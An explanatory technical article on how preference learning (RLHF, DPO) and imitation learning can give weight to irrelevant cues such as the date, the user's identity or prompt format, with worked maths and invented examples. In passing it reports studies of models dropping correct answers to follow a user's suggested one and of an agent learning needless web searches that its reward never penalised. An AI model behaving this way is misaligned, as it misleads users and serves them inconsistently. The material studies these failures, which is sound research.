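# Spurious contextual cues in preference learning: models that respond to who is asking and when

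## How models learn from choices and what makes a cue irrelevant

Preference learning means training an AI model on records of which of two outputs people, or a model standing in for them, preferred. Developers use it for chat assistants, image generators and robots, mostly because picking the better of two outputs is far easier than writing a formula for good ones. Its main weakness is that each record contains the request, the two outputs and which one was preferred, but not the reason for the choice. A model can therefore learn to predict choices from anything that happened to correlate with them, including details nobody considered when choosing, such as the name of the person asking, the date or the layout of the request. A model that relies on these details can treat the same question differently on another day, or from another person, when nothing about the question calls for it.

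### Copying an expert and comparing two replies

A language model first learns, in pretraining, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good replies from an expert. For each demonstration, training raises the probability of each next token the expert wrote. Roboticists call this kind of imitation behavioural cloning, with actions in place of tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from this kind of work, says that the model copies the expert's steps without learning why they were good.

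As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers normally leave the prompt out of the training loss, so the model does not learn to write users' questions. But every token of the reply depends on the prompt. If the experts' replies varied with something in the prompt, for whatever reason, the model can learn the same pattern.

Learning from comparisons starts from two replies to one prompt and a verdict on which is better. To turn verdicts into something a model can learn, most methods assume that each reply has a hidden score and that the gap between scores sets the odds. This is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$, replies $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a score $r$,

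$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. An option that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. For a robot or a game-playing agent, each option is a whole sequence of actions, and its score is the sum of the rewards at each step.

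A reward model is a network that learns these scores. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and reply together. Training adjusts the model so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to train the policy, the model that writes replies. The reward model scores the policy's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty with strength $\beta$ keeps the policy close to a reference model, normally the version produced by imitation training. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing strange text for which the scores are meaningless.

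Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can write the score in terms of the policy itself and train on the comparisons directly. With $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, the score of a reply is

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big),$$

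which is positive when the policy gives the reply more probability than the reference model does. With $y_w$ for the preferred reply and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The loss is averaged over the recorded comparisons. Each training step makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the reference model and the rejected one less likely, with larger updates for pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. Neither this loss nor the reward model's distinguishes features that led to the choice from features that happened to coincide with it.

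### Relevant features and spurious cues

A feature is relevant if it is part of why people prefer an output. A spurious cue correlates with people's choices in the training data but is not a reason for them. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways such a cue can arise. It may share a common cause with a relevant feature, or the data collection method may have linked the two.

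In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) express the distinction between relevant and spurious features as an assumption that human preferences would not change if only a reply's spurious features did. The assumption is false for some raters. A tired rater, for example, may pick the longer of two equally good replies because it looks more thorough, in which case length caused the choice. Moya and colleagues acknowledge this, and call a feature spurious because it should not decide the policy's behaviour after training, whether or not it sways annotators. Labelling a feature spurious therefore requires a judgement about which reasons people would stand by, which statistics on the choices alone cannot provide.

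A context cue is a feature of the situation rather than the reply, such as the user's name, the date or the format of the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts choices from the difference between two replies' scores. Both replies answer the same prompt, so they share its date, and a reward model that added three points to everything written in December would predict the same choices as one that did not, because the points cancel. The date can affect a predicted choice only by changing how much some feature of the replies counts, for instance by making brevity count for more in one month than in another. What a model learns from a context cue is therefore always a link between a kind of reply and a kind of situation.

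People want some of those pairings. Developers deliberately put the date and time into the system prompt, the block of standing instructions ahead of a conversation. An assistant that ignores the date will do badly on a question about today's news, but the date should not change its answer to 17 times 24. Similarly, a ten-year-old who asks why the sky is blue should get simpler words than a physics student, but the same physics.

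This rules out the simplest remedy, which is to make a model ignore dates and ages altogether. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) aims for a reward that does not depend on non-causal attributes of the prompt and reply. That goal seems right, but somebody still has to decide which attributes are non-causal for which prompt, and as Tien and colleagues remark, a variable can be causal in one context and not in another. A practical way to decide is to imagine the same two replies with only the cue changed, and ask whether people would then have a reason to choose differently. They would for the news question but not for the sum.

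### An invented example: December means short

In a hypothetical case, a company trains an assistant on two equally large batches of comparisons. It gathered one in December from raters told to favour short replies, and the other over the rest of the year from raters without that instruction. Short replies win 70% of the comparisons in the December batch and 30% in the other. Every prompt includes its date.

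Over the two batches together, short replies win exactly half the time, so length alone doesn't help predict a choice, but length combined with the date helps a great deal. A model can learn that short replies win in December, and this will improve its predictions on these data. The following December, it would give a three-line reply to a user who asks for a careful walk through a mortgage contract.

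Users did not want that, and neither did the raters, whose choices followed an instruction sheet rather than the date. The sheet appears nowhere in the training data, so the date served as a proxy for it. Testing the model on comparisons held back from the same two batches would not expose the problem. The same raters made those choices under the same instructions, so relying on the date would make the model look more accurate.

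The conditions in this example are common, though its clean numbers are artificial. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that the instructions to its raters changed during the project. Raters put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Lambert describes commercial preference data arriving in weekly batches over a contract of perhaps six weeks, with the early weeks used for calibration, and lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. This evidence shows that batches can differ for reasons unrelated to users, but not that a real assistant has learned to respond to the date.

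A context cue can also become tied to preferences without any change of instructions. Much feedback comes from people who type their own question and then pick between two replies. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that their aims then affect both the kind of prompt they write and the kind of reply they choose. Suppose people who want blunt answers tend to write in lower case. A model could treat lower case as a request for bluntness and misjudge people who type that way but don't want blunt answers. In a case study with two possible objectives, the paper varies the strength of this link by changing the probability that the type of prompt matches the user's objective. At one half, the two are unrelated and the confusion disappears, but data from ordinary use are not guaranteed to meet this condition.

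### Where a cue can enter

A cue can enter a model at four stages:

1. the pretraining text,
2. the demonstrations,
3. the preference data,
4. the optimization that follows.

There is evidence that unwanted behaviors arise at each stage of training. Much of it comes from OLMo, a family of open models whose developers release the checkpoints saved between stages.

A reward model's score depends partly on human choices and partly on its pretraining, which comes before any preference training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured 32 cognitive biases in language models and found that models sharing a pretrained base had more similar bias patterns than models sharing fine-tuning data. Reward models are also built from pretrained language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found differences between families of reward models that persisted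 through preference training, across many variations in the source and quantity of the preference data.

Habits that depend on wording seem to arise later in training than those that don't. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo-3-7B for arbitrary picks, such as a random popular butterfly, thirty times in one wording and then once in each of thirty everyday scenarios. Favourite answers that survived the rewording appeared on 9.8% of 4,442 questions in the pretrained model and on 12.6% after all later training, so most of them date from pretraining. Favourites that held only under the direct wording, which more closely resemble the effect of a context cue, rose from 8.0% of questions to 25.0% after fine-tuning on demonstrations and to 38.9% by the end of training. The researchers had to use a different question template for the pretrained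 model, which may explain some of the first increase but not the later one.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations can make a model more susceptible to irrelevant cues. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an irrelevant cue added, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably C, or a true fact with no bearing on the question. They counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer for the one the cue pointed to. In four of five model families, the pretrained model did this at most about 4% as often as the finished model. In OLMo-2, where intermediate checkpoints were available, the rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7% during fine-tuning on demonstrations, before any preference training, so RLHF should not be assumed to be the cause of this kind of behaviour.

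The preference stage was the source of the bias in a different experiment. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, wrote messages in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a harmless and a harmful task, and cut them off just before the result. The model had to predict heads or tails. The tasks have no bearing on how the coin lands, yet many finished chat models favour the side that leads to the harmless task. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, with the message as plain text, this tilt held steady through fine-tuning on demonstrations and rose sharply at DPO. A sister model trained for reasoning also went through DPO but never acquired the tilt. Its DPO comparisons set strong reasoning against weak reasoning, while the Instruct model's comparisons ranked chat replies, so the content of the comparisons is a likelier source of the tilt than the DPO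 algorithm.

The last stage can make a model depend on a cue even without preference data. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent by reinforcement learning on 500 factual and 500 mathematical questions, rewarding only a correct final answer. In one run they put a meaningless web-index label on the factual questions, which the agent usually solved by searching the web. On grade-school mathematics problems, the agent's web-search rate was then 40.1% with the label and 0.9% without it. A needless search did not reduce the reward if the final answer was correct, so training did not discourage the habit. Cues for the Python tool, which the agent had not learned to use well, had no comparable effect. RLHF also trains a policy on a particular set of prompts, so a similar dependence could arise even with a sound reward model.

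### Why a finished model does not reveal the stage

Suppose a tester changes only the date in a prompt and finds that a finished assistant's replies get shorter. The test has established that the date matters to this model. It has not established that preference training made it matter, and the mathematics of RLHF shows why. Rafailov and colleagues give the policy that would best satisfy the RLHF objective, and from it the relative odds of any two replies follow:

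$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}.$$

The tester observes the left-hand side, once for each date. The first term on the right reflects what the reference model learned from pretraining and demonstrations. The second reflects what the reward model learned from the comparisons and from its own pretraining. A shift on the left could come entirely from either term, or from shifts in both that partly cancel. Actual training also stops short of this ideal policy, which adds another unknown.

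Running the same test on the checkpoints before and after each training stage does a lot to narrow down which stage taught the model to respond to a cue. Retraining with only the suspect data changed would be better still. Outsiders can rarely do either with commercial models, whose developers have mostly not published full details of their training. Comparing checkpoints can also miss a cue that an early model encodes internally but does not yet act on. Gupta and colleagues looked for such cues in the activations of the pretrained models and found only weak traces of most of them. The trace was clearest for the user's suggested answer.

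The stages are also less separate than they look in the list. According to Lambert, stronger models now write most demonstrations, and those models have usually been through preference training themselves. A habit that one model learned from comparisons could therefore reach the next through demonstrations, or even through pretraining text. Qwen-2.5-7B may be an example. Of the five model families that Gupta and colleagues tested, it was the only one whose pretrained version followed irrelevant cues more often than the finished version, about 5,580 times against 3,680. Its developers had used earlier, fully trained Qwen models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation, but comparing checkpoints cannot test it.

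## When preference training gives weight to irrelevant cues, in theory

A few averages over a set of comparisons are enough to calculate how much weight a model would learn to give a cue, without training the model. The weight depends on whether the cue carries information about people's choices that the relevant features do not. A cue can therefore appear with the winning replies most of the time and still get no weight.

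### What a comparison hides

Any score splits into a part that depends on the prompt alone and a part that depends on the prompt and reply together:

$$r(x,y) = f(x) + g(x,y).$$

As with the extra points for December replies, $f$ cancels in any comparison:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = g(x,y_1) - g(x,y_2).$$

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* states that enough comparisons will, under suitable conditions, determine the difference between two replies' scores, but that no number of comparisons will determine the scores themselves. DPO has the same limit. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) note in *Selective Tie Learning* that, for a simple class of policies, the term that makes a policy's probabilities sum to one cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared.

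A context cue can therefore have an effect only through $g$, by interacting with some property of the reply, and people want some of these interactions. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* gives the example of conciseness, whose best level differs between a summary and a short story.

In the invented December example, the whole effect is an interaction. Let $\Delta s$ be $+1$ if the first reply is the shorter one and $-1$ if it is the longer one, and let $d$ be $+1$ in December and $-1$ in other months. Short replies won 70% of the December comparisons and 30% of the others, so their log-odds are $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ in December and $-0.85$ in other months. One formula covers both batches:

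$$\ln\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1)} = 0.85 \, d \, \Delta s.$$

Neither date nor shortness has its own term. A model with separate terms for date and shortness predicts 50% of these choices correctly, and a model with their product predicts 70%.

Counting how often a reward model prefers the shorter reply across a mixed set of prompts can miss a length bias that depends on the date. If the model's length preference reverses for December dates, and half of the prompts carry those dates, it will prefer the shorter reply 50% of the time and look unbiased, although the date decides every choice between a short and a long reply. The check has to measure the preference separately for each date, or change the date and see whether the ranking flips.

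### How much weight a cue receives

Moya and colleagues calculate the weight that a simple kind of model gives to a cue. The model represents each prompt $x$ and reply $y$ together as a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, called features. A feature can depend on both, such as "short reply to a December prompt", so the result applies to context cues as well as to length. The probability that the model writes $y$ in response to $x$ is proportional to $e^{\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)}$, where $\theta$ contains one weight per feature.

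The features divide into relevant ones, $\phi_c$, and spurious ones, $\phi_s$. The paper's invariance assumption, that people's preferences stay the same when only spurious features change, means that the true weights $\theta^\dagger$ behind people's choices are zero for every spurious feature. The question is whether training also gives these features zero weight.

For each comparison, let $\Delta\phi$ be the winner's features minus the loser's, and let $\tilde\theta$ be the change in the weights from the reference model. The DPO loss then becomes

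$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta \cdot \Delta\phi)\big],$$

which is ordinary logistic regression. A linear reward model has the same loss with $\beta = 1$ and reference weights of zero, so the result covers the reward models in RLHF too.

Two averages over the data determine the answer:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top].$$

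The vector $\mu$ measures how much more of each feature the winning replies have than the losing ones. The off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ show whether two features tend to be higher in the same reply.

The gradient of the loss is $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta\cdot\Delta\phi))\,\Delta\phi\big]$. The factor $1-\sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta\cdot\Delta\phi)$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong reply. Before training it is one half for every pair, so the first step moves the weights in proportion to $\mu$. Any cue that is more common among winners therefore gains weight on the first step, even if nobody cared about it.

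To find where training ends up, Moya and colleagues assume that the margins $\beta\,\tilde\theta\cdot\Delta\phi$ stay small and replace the curve $\sigma(z)$ with the straight line $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{z}{4}$. The gradient becomes

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\tilde\theta,$$

and it vanishes when

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu.$$

The straight line is off by less than 0.02 for margins up to 1, and by less than 0.12 for margins up to 2. In the December example, subtracting loser from winner gives the product $d\,\Delta s$ a mean of 0.4, and its square is always 1. With $\beta = 1$, the approximation therefore gives a weight of 0.8, compared with the exact 0.85.

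With one relevant feature and one cue, solving the two equations gives the weight of the cue:

$$\tilde\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}.$$

The term with $\mu_s$ is the mean bias, which appears when winners have more of the cue than losers do. The term with $\Sigma_{cs}$ is what the paper calls correlation leakage, and it appears when the cue and the relevant feature tend to favour the same reply. Because this term has a minus sign, a positive correlation lowers the cue's weight when winners have more of the relevant feature, although the name "leakage" suggests that weight spills over into the cue. The model will therefore give a negative weight to a cue that goes along with accuracy but is no more common among winners than among losers.

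The paper's main theorem is that if the mean bias or the correlation is nonzero, the cue's weight is "generically" nonzero at the optimum. This optimum is the one that unlimited data would give, so the nonzero weight is not due to a small sample.

### Why more of the same data does not help

A nonzero weight on a cue does no harm while the cue keeps its relation to people's choices. Moya and colleagues work out what happens when the relation changes. Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the deployment distribution, and suppose that the averages of the relevant features stay the same. The average log-probability that the model gives to people's actual choices then changes by about

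$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\tilde\theta_s \cdot \big(\mu_s^{(Q)} - \mu_s^{(P)}\big).$$

If users in the December example have no preference about length in any month, the mean of the product feature falls from 0.4 to 0. With a weight of 0.85, the formula gives a drop of 0.17. An exact calculation gives the same drop, with the average log-likelihood falling from −0.61 to −0.78. Tossing a coin would score −0.69, so the model would score worse on these users than if it had learned nothing.

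More data of the same kind would not fix this. The paper splits the model's shortfall at deployment into two gaps. The first is between the weights that would be best for deployment and the weights that unlimited training data would produce. The second is between those unlimited-data weights and the ones the developer gets from $n$ comparisons. Only the second gap depends on $n$, and the bound on it shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, apart from a small contribution from regularization. With another million comparisons from the same two batches, the developer would estimate the December effect more precisely but would not remove it.

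A simulation in the paper shows the same pattern. As the training set grew to 50,000 pairs, accuracy rose slightly on pairs like those in training but stayed just below chance on pairs where the cue had reversed.

### How often "generically" holds

Two small invented data sets show that preference training doesn't give weight to nearly every irrelevant cue, although the theorem's conditions are mild enough to suggest that it would.

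Suppose that every prompt comes from a user who signs as a doctor, and that doctors have no reason to care whether a reply sounds formal. In each pair, one reply is more accurate and one is more formal, and in 90% of pairs it is the same reply. Accuracy is the relevant feature, and formality for doctors is the cue. With each difference coded as $+1$ or $-1$,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

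The more accurate reply wins 70% of the time in both data sets, but formality sways the raters in only one of them.

| | Raters swayed by formality | Raters indifferent to formality |
|---|---|---|
| Winner is more accurate and more formal | 65% | 63% |
| Winner is only more accurate | 5% | 7% |
| Winner is only more formal | 5% | 3% |
| Winner is neither | 25% | 27% |
| $\mu$ (accuracy, formality) | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.32) |
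| Weights for $\beta = 1$ | 0.44 and 0.44 | 0.8 and 0 |

The two sets of choices look almost identical, but formality gets as much weight as accuracy in one and none in the other. The difference lies mainly in the 10% of pairs where accuracy and formality favour different replies. The swayed raters split those pairs evenly. The indifferent raters chose the accurate reply in 7 out of 10, the same rate as when it was also the formal one, so knowing which reply is formal adds nothing to a prediction that already uses accuracy. Exact logistic regression gives accuracy and formality weights of 0.48 each for the swayed raters, and 0.85 and 0 respectively for the indifferent ones.

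Both of the theorem's conditions hold for the indifferent raters. Formal replies win 66% of the time, so the mean bias is nonzero, and the correlation is 0.8. The theorem is still correct because its conclusion is only meant to hold "generically", which Moya and colleagues define in a footnote as outside a set of cases with measure zero. The exception, given in their proof, is an exact cancellation between the mean-bias term and the leakage term.

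A set of measure zero is negligible if $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ can take any values independently of each other. In preference data they can't, because people's choices link them. Take a pair with feature difference $\delta$, the first reply minus the second, and suppose that people choose according to a Bradley–Terry model with weights $\theta^\dagger$. The first reply wins with probability $\sigma(\theta^\dagger\cdot\delta) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac14\,\theta^\dagger\cdot\delta$. The winner-minus-loser difference is $\delta$ when the first reply wins and $-\delta$ when it loses, so its average for this pair is

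$$\big(2\sigma(\theta^\dagger\cdot\delta) - 1\big)\,\delta \approx \tfrac12\,(\theta^\dagger\cdot\delta)\,\delta.$$

Averaging over all pairs gives

$$\mu = \tfrac12\,\Sigma\,\theta^\dagger.$$

Substituting $\mu = \Sigma\theta^\dagger/2$ into $\Sigma\tilde\theta = (2/\beta)\mu$ gives $\tilde\theta = \theta^\dagger/\beta$. The learned weights are the true weights up to a scale factor, and every spurious feature gets a weight of exactly zero. The indifferent raters fit this result, since $\theta^\dagger = (0.8, 0)$ gives $\mu = (0.4, 0.32)$.

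The supposedly negligible exception therefore occurs whenever people choose by a Bradley–Terry model on the relevant features and the learner can represent all of those features, which are both standard assumptions. The cancellation doesn't depend on small margins, because with unlimited data the logistic loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match people's actual ones, and the true weights achieve that.

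Moya and colleagues say that their theory does not require the Bradley–Terry model of annotators and depends only on the statistics of feature differences. This is correct algebraically, but it leaves open which values $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ take in real data. Whether a cue gets any weight depends on those values, so a cue can correlate with good replies and still get none.

### What brings the weight back

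The assumptions behind the cancellation are strong, and real preference data probably break several of them at once.

The learner may lack a relevant feature. If the model cannot see accuracy in the data from the indifferent raters, it can rely only on formality, whose weight rises from 0 to 0.64. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* warns that a reward model will have it if its internal features miss any of the causes of people's choices. Every reward model probably misses some, since checking a legal or medical answer can take an expert an hour. In the December example, the missing feature is the instruction sheet.

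The raters may also respond to the cue themselves, as the swayed raters did. Most of the paper's main simulations with linear models use such raters or set the statistics by hand. The labels depend on all of the features, including the spurious ones, so the close match between predicted and learned weights does not show what happens when raters ignore the cue. One run in the appendix uses an annotator who relies only on the relevant features, which correlate with the spurious ones. Over 15,000 training steps, the weight on the spurious features overshot the predicted value, then drifted down but remained above it. Moya and colleagues attribute this to margins that had grown too large for the linear approximation, but a weight returning towards zero would look much the same.

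That points to early stopping as another source. The first step of training always moves the weights in proportion to $\mu$, so even with indifferent raters the cue starts with 80% of the weight that accuracy gets. Under the straight-line approximation with small steps, the cue's weight rises to about 0.27, when accuracy's weight is 0.46, and then falls. Getting it below 0.05 takes more than seven times as many steps as reaching the peak. The fall is slow because only a tenth of the pairs help separate the two correlated features. The paper's language-model runs make a single pass over the data, so in practice the cue may keep some weight even though its weight at the optimum is zero.

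Some preference pairs involve no human choice, because a developer may take the winner from a strong model and the loser from a weak one. Any consistent difference between the two models' outputs then contributes to $\mu_s$, even if it is unrelated to quality, and no human judgement ties $\mu$ to $\Sigma$. If the strong model also wrote more formally for some kinds of user, a model trained on the pairs would learn that pattern too. Something similar may explain the simulation in which accuracy stayed below chance on reversed pairs. Its labels came from the relevant features alone, and a learner with the true weights would have done equally well after the reversal. The cue in those data probably contained information about the choices that the relevant features lacked.

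The last source is a model too simple to represent what people prefer. Suppose that people want replies close to some ideal length, but the model can only learn that longer is better or that longer is worse. Its linear fit leaves part of the preference unexplained, and a cue that correlates with the unexplained part will gain weight. Large margins alone do not have this effect. The paper corrects for them by multiplying all the weights by a common factor, which leaves a weight of zero unchanged.

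A large neural network can represent far more features and curves than a linear model, which should reduce errors from missing features and wrongly shaped curves. The extra capacity does not fix the problems caused by swayed raters or constructed pairs. In theory, then, preference training gives weight to a cue when the cue helps predict the recorded choices beyond what the model can get from the relevant features, or when training stops before the model has separated the cue's effect from theirs.

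### The opposite error: leaving out context that matters

Hiding the date and the user's identity from the reward model would stop it from relying on them, but it creates another problem. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) point out that preference learning assumes the model receives all the information annotators used to make their choices. They call any of this information that the model lacks "hidden context" and conclude that it can lead to strange or undesirable results.

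*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* reports the known result that averaging over hidden context amounts to ranking replies by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose that 60% of users are beginners, who prefer a plain answer to a detailed one and a detailed one to a bare citation. The other 40% are experts, who put the detailed answer first, the citation second and the plain answer last. The plain answer beats each rival 60% of the time. The detailed answer beats the plain one only 40% of the time, but everyone prefers it to the citation, so its average is 70%. If all pairs are equally common in the data, a model that cannot see who is asking will rank the detailed answer first, although most users prefer the plain one.

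Nobody ranked the citation first, but without it the plain answer would have won. If the input had included the type of user, the model could have learned both rankings and given each group the answer it wanted.

Hidden context can also contribute to a model's reliance on a cue. Removing the date from the December data stops the model from linking short replies to December, but the raters' instructions stay hidden, and the model learns to be indifferent to length even though both groups of raters cared about it. *Distributional Preference Learning* proposes estimating a range of scores for each reply instead of one number, partly because this helps reveal that some context is missing. The range would not identify the missing context or show whether a model ought to use it.

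### What the data must contain

A learner can separate a cue from a relevant feature only if the data include cases where one appears without the other. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* takes the conditions for this from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with questions such as how to tell whether a drug works when doctors chose who received it.

One condition is overlap, which means that every combination of prompt and replies must have some chance of appearing in the data. No data set of free text could satisfy this literally, since most texts appear only once. The paper therefore requires overlap between features instead. Every kind of prompt should appear with every kind of reply, and if people differ in what they want, this should hold for every kind of person. For context cues, the data should include both formal and informal replies to doctors and to everyone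 else, and both short and long replies in every month.

When overlap is weak, the weight of each feature can still be estimated, but doing so takes more comparisons. In the doctors' data, where the correlation is 0.8, estimating the weight of formality to a given precision takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons as it would if the two features were unrelated. At a correlation of 0.99, it takes about 50 times as many. Unlike the shift error, this imprecision shrinks with more data of the same kind.

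The paper tests this on UltraFeedback, a public preference data set that rates replies for truthfulness and for following instructions. The researchers generated new preferences from a fixed formula, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and varied how strongly the two ratings correlated in the training data. In the full data set the correlation is 0.63. They then tested the reward models on pairs where the correlation was negative. Accuracy on these pairs was 64.5% after training with no correlation and 57.8% after training with a correlation of 0.9. On new pairs like the training data, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. Both features were relevant here, but the models failed to learn how much each one counted.

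The other condition is that no unrecorded trait of the raters influences both the texts they see and the choices they make, a problem known in causal inference as confounding. The condition fails for the imagined users who type in lower case and want blunt answers. It also fails for the medical experts in the paper's example, who ask about specialist topics and like replies full of jargon. A model trained on the experts' choices may give the same jargon to a worried patient.

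Recording the trait helps only if there is also overlap, meaning that users with different traits submit the same types of prompt. In the paper's case study, users had one of two objectives, helpfulness or harmlessness, and the reward models received each user's objective as an input. When the objective fully determined the type of prompt, all the models were just under 55% accurate on the opposite pairing, such as a harmlessness-minded user with an ordinary request for help, where chance is 50%. Accuracy improved as the link between objective and prompt weakened. The counterfactual labels were synthetic, so the exact figures matter less than the direction.

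Assigning prompts to raters at random removes the correlation between what raters want and the prompts they judge. However, raters then judge replies to questions they never had, and they may be worse at this.

Even full overlap between the cue and the replies is not always enough to isolate the cue's effect. The December data contain short and long replies in both periods, so a learner can measure precisely how the preference for short replies changes with the date. But it cannot separate the date's effect from the instruction sheet's, because every December rater had the sheet and nobody else did. To separate them, the company would have to give each set of instructions to some raters in every month. If half of the raters in each month had the sheet, short replies would win half of the comparisons every month, and the data would contain no December effect for a model to learn.

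## Experiments with agents that imitate an expert

The term "causal confusion" comes from imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions, without comparisons between outputs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) described policies that fail because they misidentify the causes of the expert's actions. The problem is convenient to study in imitation learning because a researcher can let the policy act and see whether it fails.

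### The driver and the brake light

The best-known example is a thought experiment. A camera records the view through a car's windscreen and the dashboard while a human drives. When a pedestrian steps out, the driver brakes, which turns on a dashboard light. One policy trains on the full image and another on the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's recorded actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

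Testing the rule on recorded driving does not reveal the mistake. Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second, and in 100 seconds the driver stops once, for ten seconds. The rule "brake if the light is on" gives the wrong action in two of the 1,000 frames, when the driver starts to brake and when the driver lets go. It is therefore 99.8% accurate, and would be about as accurate on any held-out recording of the same driver. But a car that followed the rule on its own would never brake, because the light comes on only after braking has started.

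### Adding a cue on purpose

To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues added such a cue to five tasks: MountainCar (getting a weak car out of a valley), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version of each task, the policy could see the previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the screen. In the other, random noise replaced the number, or the screen had no added symbol. Both versions used the same networks and demonstrations.

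All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. As the number of demonstrations grew, the scores of policies without the cue approached the expert's, while policies with the cue needed many more demonstrations to score as well or never did. In Pong, the policy with the cue had lower error on held-out demonstrations than the policy without it, but scored lower in play.

The paper also cites a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where nobody had planted a cue. A policy given the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But when it controlled the car, it drove only 54% as far as the other policy and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also had nearly twice as many collisions, though these varied a lot between runs.

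Further analysis of the recordings does not necessarily show which features the expert used. In MountainCar, the previous action carried 0.65 bits of information about the expert's next action, while the two features the expert used carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits. Standard methods for finding causes in recorded data check whether a feature still carries information once the previous state and action are known. All three carried less than 0.03 bits on this test, because the car's previous state and action determine its current state. These methods would therefore have identified none of them as a cause of the expert's actions.

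### Choosing among causal graphs

De Haan and colleagues therefore turned to experiments. Each of $n$ features is either a cause of the expert's action or not, which gives $2^n$ candidate causal graphs. They write a graph as a list $G$ of ones and zeros and train a single network to act under all of them:

$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi\big([X \odot G,\; G]\big).$$

The product $X \odot G$ sets to zero every feature that the graph leaves out, and the network also receives $G$. Because training uses randomly chosen graphs, the network in the driving example would learn to predict the driver's action from the pedestrian alone, the light alone, both or neither.

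The paper then offers two procedures for picking a graph. In the first, the agent plays each episode under one graph, and a linear regression on the scores so far estimates how much each feature helps. Later episodes favour graphs with the helpful features. The regression needs only one weight per feature, even in Pong, where 30 features allow about a billion graphs. The second procedure asks the expert what to do in the situations where the candidate policies disagree most, and picks the graph that best fits the answers.

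In MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs identified the true causes and recovered most of the lost score within tens of episodes. In Pong and UpNDown, they raised the score to that of a policy trained on the same compressed images without the cue. Expert queries also worked on MountainCar and Hopper, and took far fewer questions than DAgger, the standard method in which an expert labels situations the learner has reached. DAgger needed hundreds of labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar scores. Expert queries were ineffective on the Atari games.

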